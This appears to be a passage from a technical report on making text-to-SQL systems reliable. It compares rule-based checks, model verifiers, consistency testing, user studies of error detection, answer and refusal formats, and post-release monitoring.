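- doesn't read a large table without a date limit.

If the query breaks a rule, the software lists the violations and prompts the model to fix the query or decline to answer. If the query still breaks a rule after three revisions, the software rejects it.

In one example, a manager responsible for car dealers in the West region asked, "What was service revenue last month?" A model given only the schema added up the right columns but left out four required filters and the restriction to the West, so the manager would have seen a figure that included other regions' dealers. GROUND's query included all the filters and the restriction.

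The main test used 100 questions about invented car dealership data. Of these, 82 needed a query and 18 needed a refusal or a clarifying question. All four systems used Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the model had | Right values | Left out a required filter | Broke the access rule | Declined or asked correctly when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 78% | 78% | 89% |
| Selected parts of the schema | 0% | 53% | 53% | 72% |
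| Written definitions | 50% | 0% | 35% | 89% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

(One passage in the paper puts access violations with written definitions at 35–47%, but its results show 35% in this test and 33% in a second one.)

Only GROUND had the access rule in its prompt. The other systems were given the user's identity but not which rows that user could see, so they had to guess. The checks sent back only 9 of the 82 queries, and the other 73 passed at the first attempt. This suggests that the fuller prompt, rather than the checks, accounts for most of the improvement.

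GROUND's score of zero violations is also partly guaranteed by its design, because the same checks enforce the rules and score the system. A query that breaks a rule in a way the checks can't detect passes both times. The share of correct values is better evidence because it compares results, although most of the reference queries in this test came from the same definitions.

Software can confirm that a query has a date filter, but not that the filter covers the year the user had in mind. In three of GROUND's four wrong results, the question didn't mention a year. The reference queries assumed 2025, while GROUND's queries used the current year to date and satisfied every rule.

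A second test used 271,718 real complaints to the US vehicle-safety agency and 40 questions with reference queries written by hand. Each carmaker's analysts were allowed to see only complaints about their own company. GROUND got all the values right, compared with 68% for written definitions alone, and never broke the access rule. In three later runs with the same model, it got 97% right.

*GROUND* also reports a test with 40 deliberately difficult questions about the same data. Four models each answered every question three times. None of the queries left out a required filter or broke the access rule, but many were still wrong. Subtracting the share of right values from the share of queries that ran gives a rough upper limit on silent failures.

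| Model with GROUND | Queries that ran | Right values | Ran but returned wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 86% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 60% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 25% | 38% |

Even Opus invented a formula for "year-over-year change", which the definitions didn't contain, and did so in all three runs.

In the main test, GROUND used five times as many tokens per question as a model with only the schema (10,714 instead of 2,140) and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. The checks themselves add little overhead. Most of the extra tokens are definitions that stay the same from one question to the next, so storing the processed prompt for reuse should reduce the computation.

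Fixed rules work best for preventing things that must never happen, such as showing one carmaker's data to another. But GROUND's checks rely partly on matching text patterns, which can miss violations in unusual SQL. A company should therefore also control access with the database's own permissions, which apply however the model writes the query.

### Rules taken from an ontology

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, by Allemang and Sequeda, describes an earlier system that took its rules from an ontology, a formal description of business concepts and the links between them. GPT-4 wrote SPARQL queries for a knowledge graph to answer the insurance questions used in many semantic-layer tests.

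One rule in the ontology, for example, is that the link "sold by agent" runs from a policy to an agent. If a query reverses the link, the software describes the mistake in a sentence and GPT-4 rewrites the query. If the query still breaks a rule after three repairs, the system returns "unknown".

With this check, 72.55% of answers were right, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. The score therefore stays above zero until the penalty X reaches about 3.7, compared with about 1.2 without the check.

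The wrong answers had all passed the check, which tests only whether a query fits the ontology. In the repair step, GPT-4 receives the faulty query and the list of mistakes but not the user's question, so a repaired query can satisfy the rules but no longer answer the question.

The rules worked much less well on other data. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested them on UniProt, a public protein database, with answers from seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. The eight rules flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so a flag did not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

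Two of the rules flag queries that return internal identifiers instead of readable names. These rules make sense for business users, but the answers in this test consisted largely of identifiers, which probably explains many of the false alarms. The other six rules flagged 35% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones.

Orzechowski and colleagues also built a check from the ontology that UniProt's own experts publish. It flagged 19% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. Many of the false alarms came from data that used terms the ontology didn't declare. The check also missed all 245 test queries that had been altered only in meaning, for example by replacing a count of rows with a count of distinct values. Before a company lets its rules block answers, it should test those rules on queries it knows are correct.

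### Asking a model to check the query

A language model can try to judge whether a query fits the wording of a question, which rules can't do. Alrashed and colleagues compared three verifiers that take this approach, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh conversation so that the reasoning behind the original query wouldn't influence the verdict.

Direct critique is the simplest. The model gets the question, the schema and the SQL, and decides whether the SQL is correct.

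Back-translation turns the SQL back into a question. The model that does this doesn't see the user's question, so it can't copy the intended meaning. A second model call compares the two questions and scores their similarity from 1 to 5, and the verifier rejects anything below 4. If a query for last month's revenue lacks a date filter, the error is easy to spot because the back-translation doesn't mention the month. It might be "What is the total value of all paid orders from ordinary customers?"

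The invented-database test works like the small tests programmers write for their code. The model makes up a few rows of data and states the answer a correct query should return. Software then runs the SQL on those rows and rejects the query if the result differs. For the manager's question, the model might invent a paid order of 200 and a refunded order of 100, with an expected revenue of 200. A query that doesn't exclude refunds would return 300 and be rejected.

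All three verifiers can miss an error if the checking model shares the misunderstanding that caused it. For example, if the model hasn't been told that revenue excludes test accounts, it probably won't invent a test account, and it will accept a back-translation that leaves them in.

Alrashed and colleagues tested the verifiers on queries that a strong text-to-SQL system wrote for questions from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. They also included the reference queries as examples that a verifier should accept.

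| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 8 seconds |
| Back-translation | 65.8% | 15.8% | 41 seconds |
| Invented database | 59.5% | 16.9% | 51 seconds |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | Over 90 seconds |

The delay is this long only if the verifiers run one after another. Running them at the same time would cut the wait to about 50 seconds, but the company would still pay for five model calls.

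Requiring all three verifiers to accept a query catches more errors because they often miss different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 30% of wrong queries would get past all three. The actual figure is 36%, so the verifiers miss the same errors more often than chance would predict.

In a small sample checked by hand, the wrong queries that the verifiers accepted often left out a column the user had asked for or used too broad a filter. The verifiers rejected some correct queries for using an unexpected method, such as MAX where the reference query sorted the rows and took the first one.

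Faulty reference queries make these rates look worse than they are. After auditing a sample, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that the invented-database test rejects about 4.2% of correct queries (99% interval 1.8% to 8.6%) and accepts about 41.2% of wrong ones (32.5% to 49.8%). The second estimate may be too low, because they counted an accepted query as correct if it disagreed with a faulty reference, even though both queries could be wrong.

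### What a verifier does to 100 answers

Without a verifier, the text-to-SQL system in this test got 73 of every 100 questions right and 27 wrong. The results with each verifier come from the published coverage and selective accuracy.

| Verifier | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| Back-translation | 63 | 19 | 18 |
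| Invented database | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| All three must accept | 49 | 10 | 41 |

The method's three verifiers together flag 64% of errors, the figure highlighted in the abstract. They also block a third of the correct queries, and 24 of their 41 refusals withhold a right answer.

The combined check withholds 24 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so it raises the score only if X is above about 1.4. Once X passes about 4.9, refusing everything scores better, because the ten remaining wrong answers outweigh the 49 right ones. Direct critique alone is much faster and scores higher than the combined check until X reaches about 1.7. The combined check is therefore the best choice in the table only when X is between about 1.7 and 4.9. Its true result is probably somewhat better, because some of the 24 answers counted as right matched a faulty reference.

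A company can do the same calculation for its own system. If p is the share of queries that are right, a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate, a verifier pays when

X > pb / ((1 − p)(1 − a)).

The top of the fraction is the share of right answers lost, and the bottom is the share of wrong answers stopped. When p is 73%, the combined check needs an X above 1.4. If the system were right 90% of the time and the verifier's rates stayed the same, X would need to exceed 4.6. A more accurate system gives the verifier more right answers to block and fewer wrong ones to catch, so a worthwhile check may do more harm than good after the company switches to a better model.

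### The same accuracy with opposite mistakes

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set for verifiers with 1,019 correct queries and 999 wrong ones, excluding questions with faulty references. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 judged the queries directly and were right 75.16% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This average hides which mistakes the models made. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had exactly the same accuracy, 76.81%, but GPT-4o was much stricter.

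| Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 13.8% |

A company that fears wrong numbers would prefer GPT-4o as a verifier, and one that fears false refusals would prefer Gemini.

GPT-4o let through 15% of the wrong queries in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, while direct critique with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro let through 78% in the test by Alrashed and colleagues. Much of this difference probably comes from the queries themselves, because some of those in *NL2SQL-BUGs* were written by older and weaker systems, whose mistakes may be easier to see. The prompts also differed. A company therefore can't use a published rate to predict how well a verifier will work on its own data, and needs to test the verifier on wrong queries that its own system has written.

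Liu and colleagues also asked the models what kind of error each query contained. GPT-4o named the error in 67% of cases when a query left out a condition that the question stated, and in 14% when the question only implied the condition. None of the six models ever identified a wrong join type, and the best of them identified mistakes in handling duplicates only 7% of the time. A model may reject a query without naming the right error, so these figures don't measure false acceptance.

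The manager's question only implies finance's rule about refunds, so a verifier needs the company's written definitions as much as the model that writes the query does.

### Changing the question and comparing the answers

Metamorphic testing changes a question in a way that has a predictable effect on the answer. Suppose the manager asks for all orders above $200, and the system also runs the question for orders above $300. Every order in the $300 list must also appear in the $200 list. If one doesn't, the system can tell that at least one of the queries is wrong without needing a reference query.

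*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (2025) presents SQLHD, which applies metamorphic tests first to the model's choice of tables and columns and then to the SQL. SQLHD changes, for example, the range in a comparison, a word such as "highest", or the whole database. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, MRSQLGen, which rewrites the question and checks whether the results stay consistent.

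SQLHD's F1 scores range from 69.36% to 82.76%, higher than those of models asked to evaluate their own work. But F1 depends on how many of the test queries are wrong. A detector that flags every query scores 67% if half of them are wrong and 43% if 27% are. An F1 of 69% could therefore be much better than flagging everything or barely better, so the false acceptance and false rejection rates would be more useful to a buyer.

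These tests also miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. If it includes refunded orders in both lists, every order above $300 still appears among those above $200.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A system can also answer the same question several times and refuse if the answers differ too much. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, the model writes 50 queries for each question. Software groups the queries by result and uses the largest group's share as a confidence score. If 40 of 50 usable queries return $500, the score is 80%, and the system gives that answer if the score is above its threshold.

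The threshold in that study comes from questions with known answers. Its statistical guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses to answer. If the limit is 5% and the system answers only 20 of 100 questions, five of those 20 answers could be wrong, so a user who sees an answer could face a 25% chance of error.

Running 50 queries on a large database can be slow and take a lot of computation. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also checks whether the queries have similar text or use the same tables and columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes these checks as requiring less computation but being less reliable than comparing results.

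According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), agreement between queries should indicate a correct result because correct queries return the same result, while wrong ones tend to contain different errors and return different results. Its system writes 16 queries, discards those that fail or return nothing, and chooses the most common result.

The argument holds for random slips, such as a join that the model gets wrong in one run out of ten, but not for misreadings, which can recur because every run starts with the same question, schema and model. If nothing in the prompt mentions refunds or test accounts, 45 of 50 runs might return $1,000, and the high score would show only that the model usually interprets "revenue" the same way.

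*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared agreement among queries with other signals of correctness on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and its most common query was right 45% of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

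| Signal | Chance of ranking the right query higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50% |
| Repeated runs return the same result | 61% |
| Repeated runs produce the same SQL | 68% |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 78% |
| Both judges combined | 82% |

Agreement helped a little, but no threshold produced a group of answers with a low error rate. With the two judges combined, the system could answer 27% of the questions, but it got 24% of those wrong. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 right answers, 7 wrong ones and 73 refusals. This is better than refusing every question only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about three times the credit for a right one.

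The two judges work better together because they come from different companies and make different mistakes; their scores had a correlation of only 0.43. A judge from another company is more likely to detect a misreading that the first model repeats on every run, but it can't supply a definition that neither model has. When Richardson gave a judge the database schema as well as the question and the SQL, its performance didn't improve. Adding BIRD's notes on what the data mean raised performance from 69% to 72%.

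The judge's strength matters too. GPT-4o-mini had a smaller advantage over agreement when it judged queries written by a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were subtler.

A company with a stable database can train its own verifier instead. Richardson trained several on 6,400 queries labelled as right or wrong. On databases from the training data, the verifiers ranked the right query higher 77% to 80% of the time, about as often as the large judges. On new databases, their accuracy fell to about 66%, below GPT-4o's. With a target error rate of 20%, a system using a small trained verifier could answer 21% of the questions on familiar databases, compared with 9% using the GPT-4o judge and 1% using agreement. The trained verifier also needs no extra call to a large model.

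### Newer judges, and what to do with a rejected query

Orzechowski and colleagues tested newer models, though with SPARQL queries rather than SQL. Each of the seven models judged its own answers, given the question, the query and the results. Across all seven, the models let through 60% of the wrong answers and blocked 16% of the right ones, almost the same rates as in the invented-database test with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

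About 15.5% of the checked answers were wrong. Out of 100 answers, the judges would therefore block about 14 right ones to stop 6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if X is above about 2.2. Judges from a different company might do better, since a model that judges its own answer may repeat the misreading that led to it.

The judges looked far better on errors that the researchers had inserted into correct queries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 98.7% of these. Many of the inserted errors made the query return nothing, whereas almost all the real wrong answers looked plausible. Weaker models also judged some of the real answers, which explains part of the gap. A buyer should still ask whether a vendor tested its verifier on real mistakes or inserted ones.

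When a verifier rejects a query, the system can refuse or try again. In this study, when the models retried with the judge's reasons, they fixed 40 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong. Richardson tested a simpler version, in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own query once. Accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, and the model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries.

Retries can work if the verifier is precise enough. Hong and colleagues trained a model to identify specific types of SQL error and used its output to guide the repair. On BIRD and Spider, this improved the results of both a standard and a stronger text-to-SQL system without spoiling correct queries. A builder who wants to use retries should count how many right answers they spoil and how many wrong ones they fix. If they spoil more than they fix, the system should refuse to answer instead of retrying.

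A verifier can't make up for a system that is usually wrong. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 12% correctly. The judge rejected 53% of its wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. If the model had given an answer every time, about four in five of the answers that passed the check would still have been wrong.

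## Presenting answers and refusals so that people notice errors

Automatic checks leave some wrong answers for people to catch. When Alrashed and colleagues required all three of their verifiers to accept a query, about 17% of the answers that passed were wrong. The harm these answers do depends partly on how many of them readers notice. Experiments suggest that readers miss many, even if they know SQL.

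### People who can read SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL. Half used a commercial text-to-SQL product built on GPT-4o, which showed them the query before they ran it. The other half wrote their own queries. The product's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the others. With ten people in each group, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and part of it comes from one session in which the product kept timing out.

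Of the product users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

Participants' comments didn't reliably indicate whether they had the right answer. Four of the product's users made usable recordings of themselves thinking aloud. They voiced satisfaction at some point during 23 tasks, and their final answer was wrong in 10 of these. The study can't show how many of the model's mistakes users caught, because nobody recorded the model's queries before users edited them.

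Earlier studies tried to make queries easier to check. *DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that explains a query step by step and runs it on a small sample of the data, so that users can work out the answer by hand. In a sample with two orders and three payments, for example, a user could add up the orders to get 150 and see that the query returns 250. The study had only 12 users, and according to Ipeirotis and Zheng, some of them struggled to follow the explanations of joins, the step where double counting occurs.

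Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, compared a copy of this tool with a diagram of the query, a chatbot and direct editing of the SQL. The longer version of the study, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, reports that the 26 participants repaired between 53% and 60% of the queries with each method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half the participants ranked the step-by-step tool most useful, and they found it better for locating errors than for fixing them.

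These repair rates are now mainly of historical interest because older models wrote the queries. The study used only incorrect queries, so it didn't test whether people would suspect an error in ordinary use.

A later tool, *SQLucid* (2024), combines editable explanations with highlights that link the question to the SQL. Half of its 30 test participants had never used SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid and 67% with a version of Narechania and colleagues' tool. Better presentation can therefore help, at least when people are looking for errors.

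### People who can't read the query

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested people more like the sales manager. Ten marketing and sales professionals reviewed eight AI analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. They saw an accurate plain-language explanation of each analysis, with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. The three best reviewers earned a bonus.

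The participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some of the serious ones. Many flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. Most participants, for example, didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one, which is a problem for text-to-SQL because many silent failures come from a missing filter.

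In a second survey, 18 people saw the explanations divided into separate steps. The steps clearly helped people notice only one flaw, in which the AI had to consider prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten who had read an ordinary paragraph. When the steps also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed it. The groups were small. The analyses were also more complicated than a monthly total, so people might do better with simple revenue questions.

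Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, asked 90 people whose work involves data to rate ten statements about visits to an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One was that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the analysis had left out the age filter, so the figure covered all ages.

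| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statements | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Python code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps of the analysis, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The code made people doubt the incorrect statements, but 25 of the 30 people who saw it had at least some coding experience, and the code included explanatory comments. The steps look much more effective, but the software had already found the errors and marked them in red. The result shows that people heed a warning, but not that they can find an unmarked error by reading the steps. If a company's software could identify silent failures this reliably, it could block them.

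Showing the SQL makes sense for analysts, who can check its filters and joins. Ipeirotis and Zheng recommend it as a default but call its effect on error detection an untested hypothesis. To a manager who can't read SQL, the query may only make the answer look more carefully checked.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations and links to sources affect trust. In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they agreed with the wrong answers.

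| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, probably because a language model can write a fluent justification for either. For example, a model that failed to exclude refunds could write that it "added up all November orders to calculate total revenue", which sounds sensible.

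Some explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison when they wrote the explanations, and only three explanations contained contradictions. Still, the result suggests that giving readers figures they can compare with the answer may help them notice errors.

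The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people, many of whom said they check AI output. A company shouldn't count on such reports and should put the most important facts next to the number instead of behind a link.

In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), 13 of 14 healthcare professionals preferred an interface that could hold a conversation, and 10 trusted its results more. These responses measure user satisfaction, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether the professionals would have noticed a wrong result.

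### What to show with an answer

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) recommends showing the queries, records and definitions behind each answer. For the sales manager, the product could present them like this:

```
Revenue, November 2026: $500

Definition: paid orders from ordinary customers (approved by finance)
Period: 1 to 30 November 2026, by order date
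Orders counted: 1 of 3
Refunded orders: left out (1 order, $300)
Test accounts: left out (1 order, $200)
Comparison: this method gives $400 for October; finance reported $400
Query: built by software from the approved definition
```

Software should fill in these lines from the query and the rows it used, because a model might describe what the user asked for instead of what the query did. If the software can't work out a line, it should print "unknown".

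The lines about refunds and test accounts should appear with every revenue figure, even if the query has no such filters. If the query had left out both filters, the manager would see "Refunded orders: included" next to a figure of $1,000. Virk and Liu's findings suggest that this statement would be easier to notice than a missing step, though they didn't test this format.

Another check is to compare the number of rows the query adds up with the number of orders. If a join counts some orders twice, there may be more rows than orders. The software can make this comparison and warn the user, who shouldn't have to do it by hand.

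A comparison with a known figure can be misleading if the known period is too simple. The company's only October order was a paid one from an ordinary customer, so a query that failed to filter out refunds and test orders would also return $400. A month with both refunds and test orders would make the comparison more useful.

The last line is also the place for the fallback label when the model wrote the SQL itself.

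An answer should also mention any other reasonable reading of the question, but models often don't do this. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested four models on 204 requests that left one choice open, such as how to calculate the average rental price per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. The models mentioned the choice in only 38% to 70% of cases, even though the prompt told them to state their assumptions.

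When asked directly, the models could usually calculate the answer for the reading they had left out. Xu, Lin and Ma therefore had the system first decide whether a request was open, then answer each reading in a separate model call. This raised the share of open requests that got an answer for every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points compared with giving a single answer. The method also needed fewer replies from users than asking clarifying questions. However, the conversations were simulated, so they don't show whether real users would pick the more flattering figure.

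A system can also confirm what the user means before calculating anything. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that restates the question in ordinary language and waits for the user to agree. The manager might see "Revenue from paid orders by ordinary customers, 1 to 30 November 2026. Is this what you want?" Software then builds the query from the confirmed question, so a model can't change its meaning afterwards. Wu publishes no performance figures, so it's unclear how often users catch a misreading and how often they agree without checking.

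### What to include in a refusal

None of these studies compared different kinds of refusal with real users, so advice about their content rests on practice. Wu's system offers the nearest questions it can answer. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* also asks the system to explain why it withheld a result. If the manager asks for last month's profit, a useful refusal might look like this:

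```
No profit figure is available for November 2026.

Missing: the database records sales but no costs.
Possible meanings: gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods)
  or net profit (revenue minus all costs). Both need cost data.
Available instead: "What was revenue in November?"
  "How many paid orders were there in November?"
Contact: the finance team, which keeps the cost accounts.
```

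The suggested alternatives are questions rather than figures, because someone in a hurry could copy a revenue figure into a report and label it "profit". The software should also confirm that it can answer a question before suggesting it.

When the system refuses to answer, it has to give the real reason. If a verifier rejected the query, the data may well exist, so the system should offer to send the question to an analyst. If the user doesn't have permission, the system should explain how to request access without revealing restricted data.

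### Checking the system after release

Complaints undercount silent failures far more than false refusals. Suppose a system gives 60 wrong numbers and 40 false refusals in a month. If users notice one in ten of the wrong numbers and report half of those, the company receives three complaints about them. Users notice every false refusal, so if they report half, the company receives 20 complaints. A manager who relied on complaints would probably make the system refuse less often, which could increase the number of silent failures.

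A drop in follow-up questions from users can also be misleading. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 65% of people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources wanted to ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, only 28% did, although the answer was just as wrong.

The company therefore needs to look for errors itself. It can rerun some questions from the test set it built before release every day or week, and after any change to the model, prompt, definitions or tables. Questions about closed periods work best, because November's revenue should stay at $500 unless someone corrects the records or changes the rule. The set should also include questions that the system must refuse, such as a request for profit. If the system starts giving a profit figure, someone should investigate before users rely on it.

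Test questions with known answers can't reveal every new kind of mistake, so an analyst should also check a random sample of real answers. The analyst should work out each answer before looking at the system's, to avoid being influenced. Even if 100 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The company can check additional answers where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm. *FD-NL2SQL* (2026), a system for clinical data, suggests using the model's confidence to select queries for review and adds expert-approved queries to its examples. But reviewing only low-confidence queries would miss misreadings that the model repeats with high confidence. The company should keep these additional answers separate from the random sample, because a sample of risky answers doesn't give the overall error rate.

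The system should log each refusal with the question, the reason and, where possible, what the user did next. An analyst can then check a sample of the log for false refusals. A sudden increase in refusals may mean that someone has renamed a column, and a sudden drop may mean that a new model is answering questions it should refuse.

This advice on monitoring also comes mostly from practice, but a company can test how well its own readers notice errors. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose giving people queries with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch. Suppose 20 employees each review ten practice answers, three of them wrong, and together catch 12 of the 60 errors, or 20%. With the invented costs used earlier, the penalty for a wrong answer, X, would then be 8.2, and the system should answer only when its estimated chance of being correct is at least 89%. The company can repeat the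 test with a different answer format to see whether people catch more errors. It should also count how many correct answers they reject.
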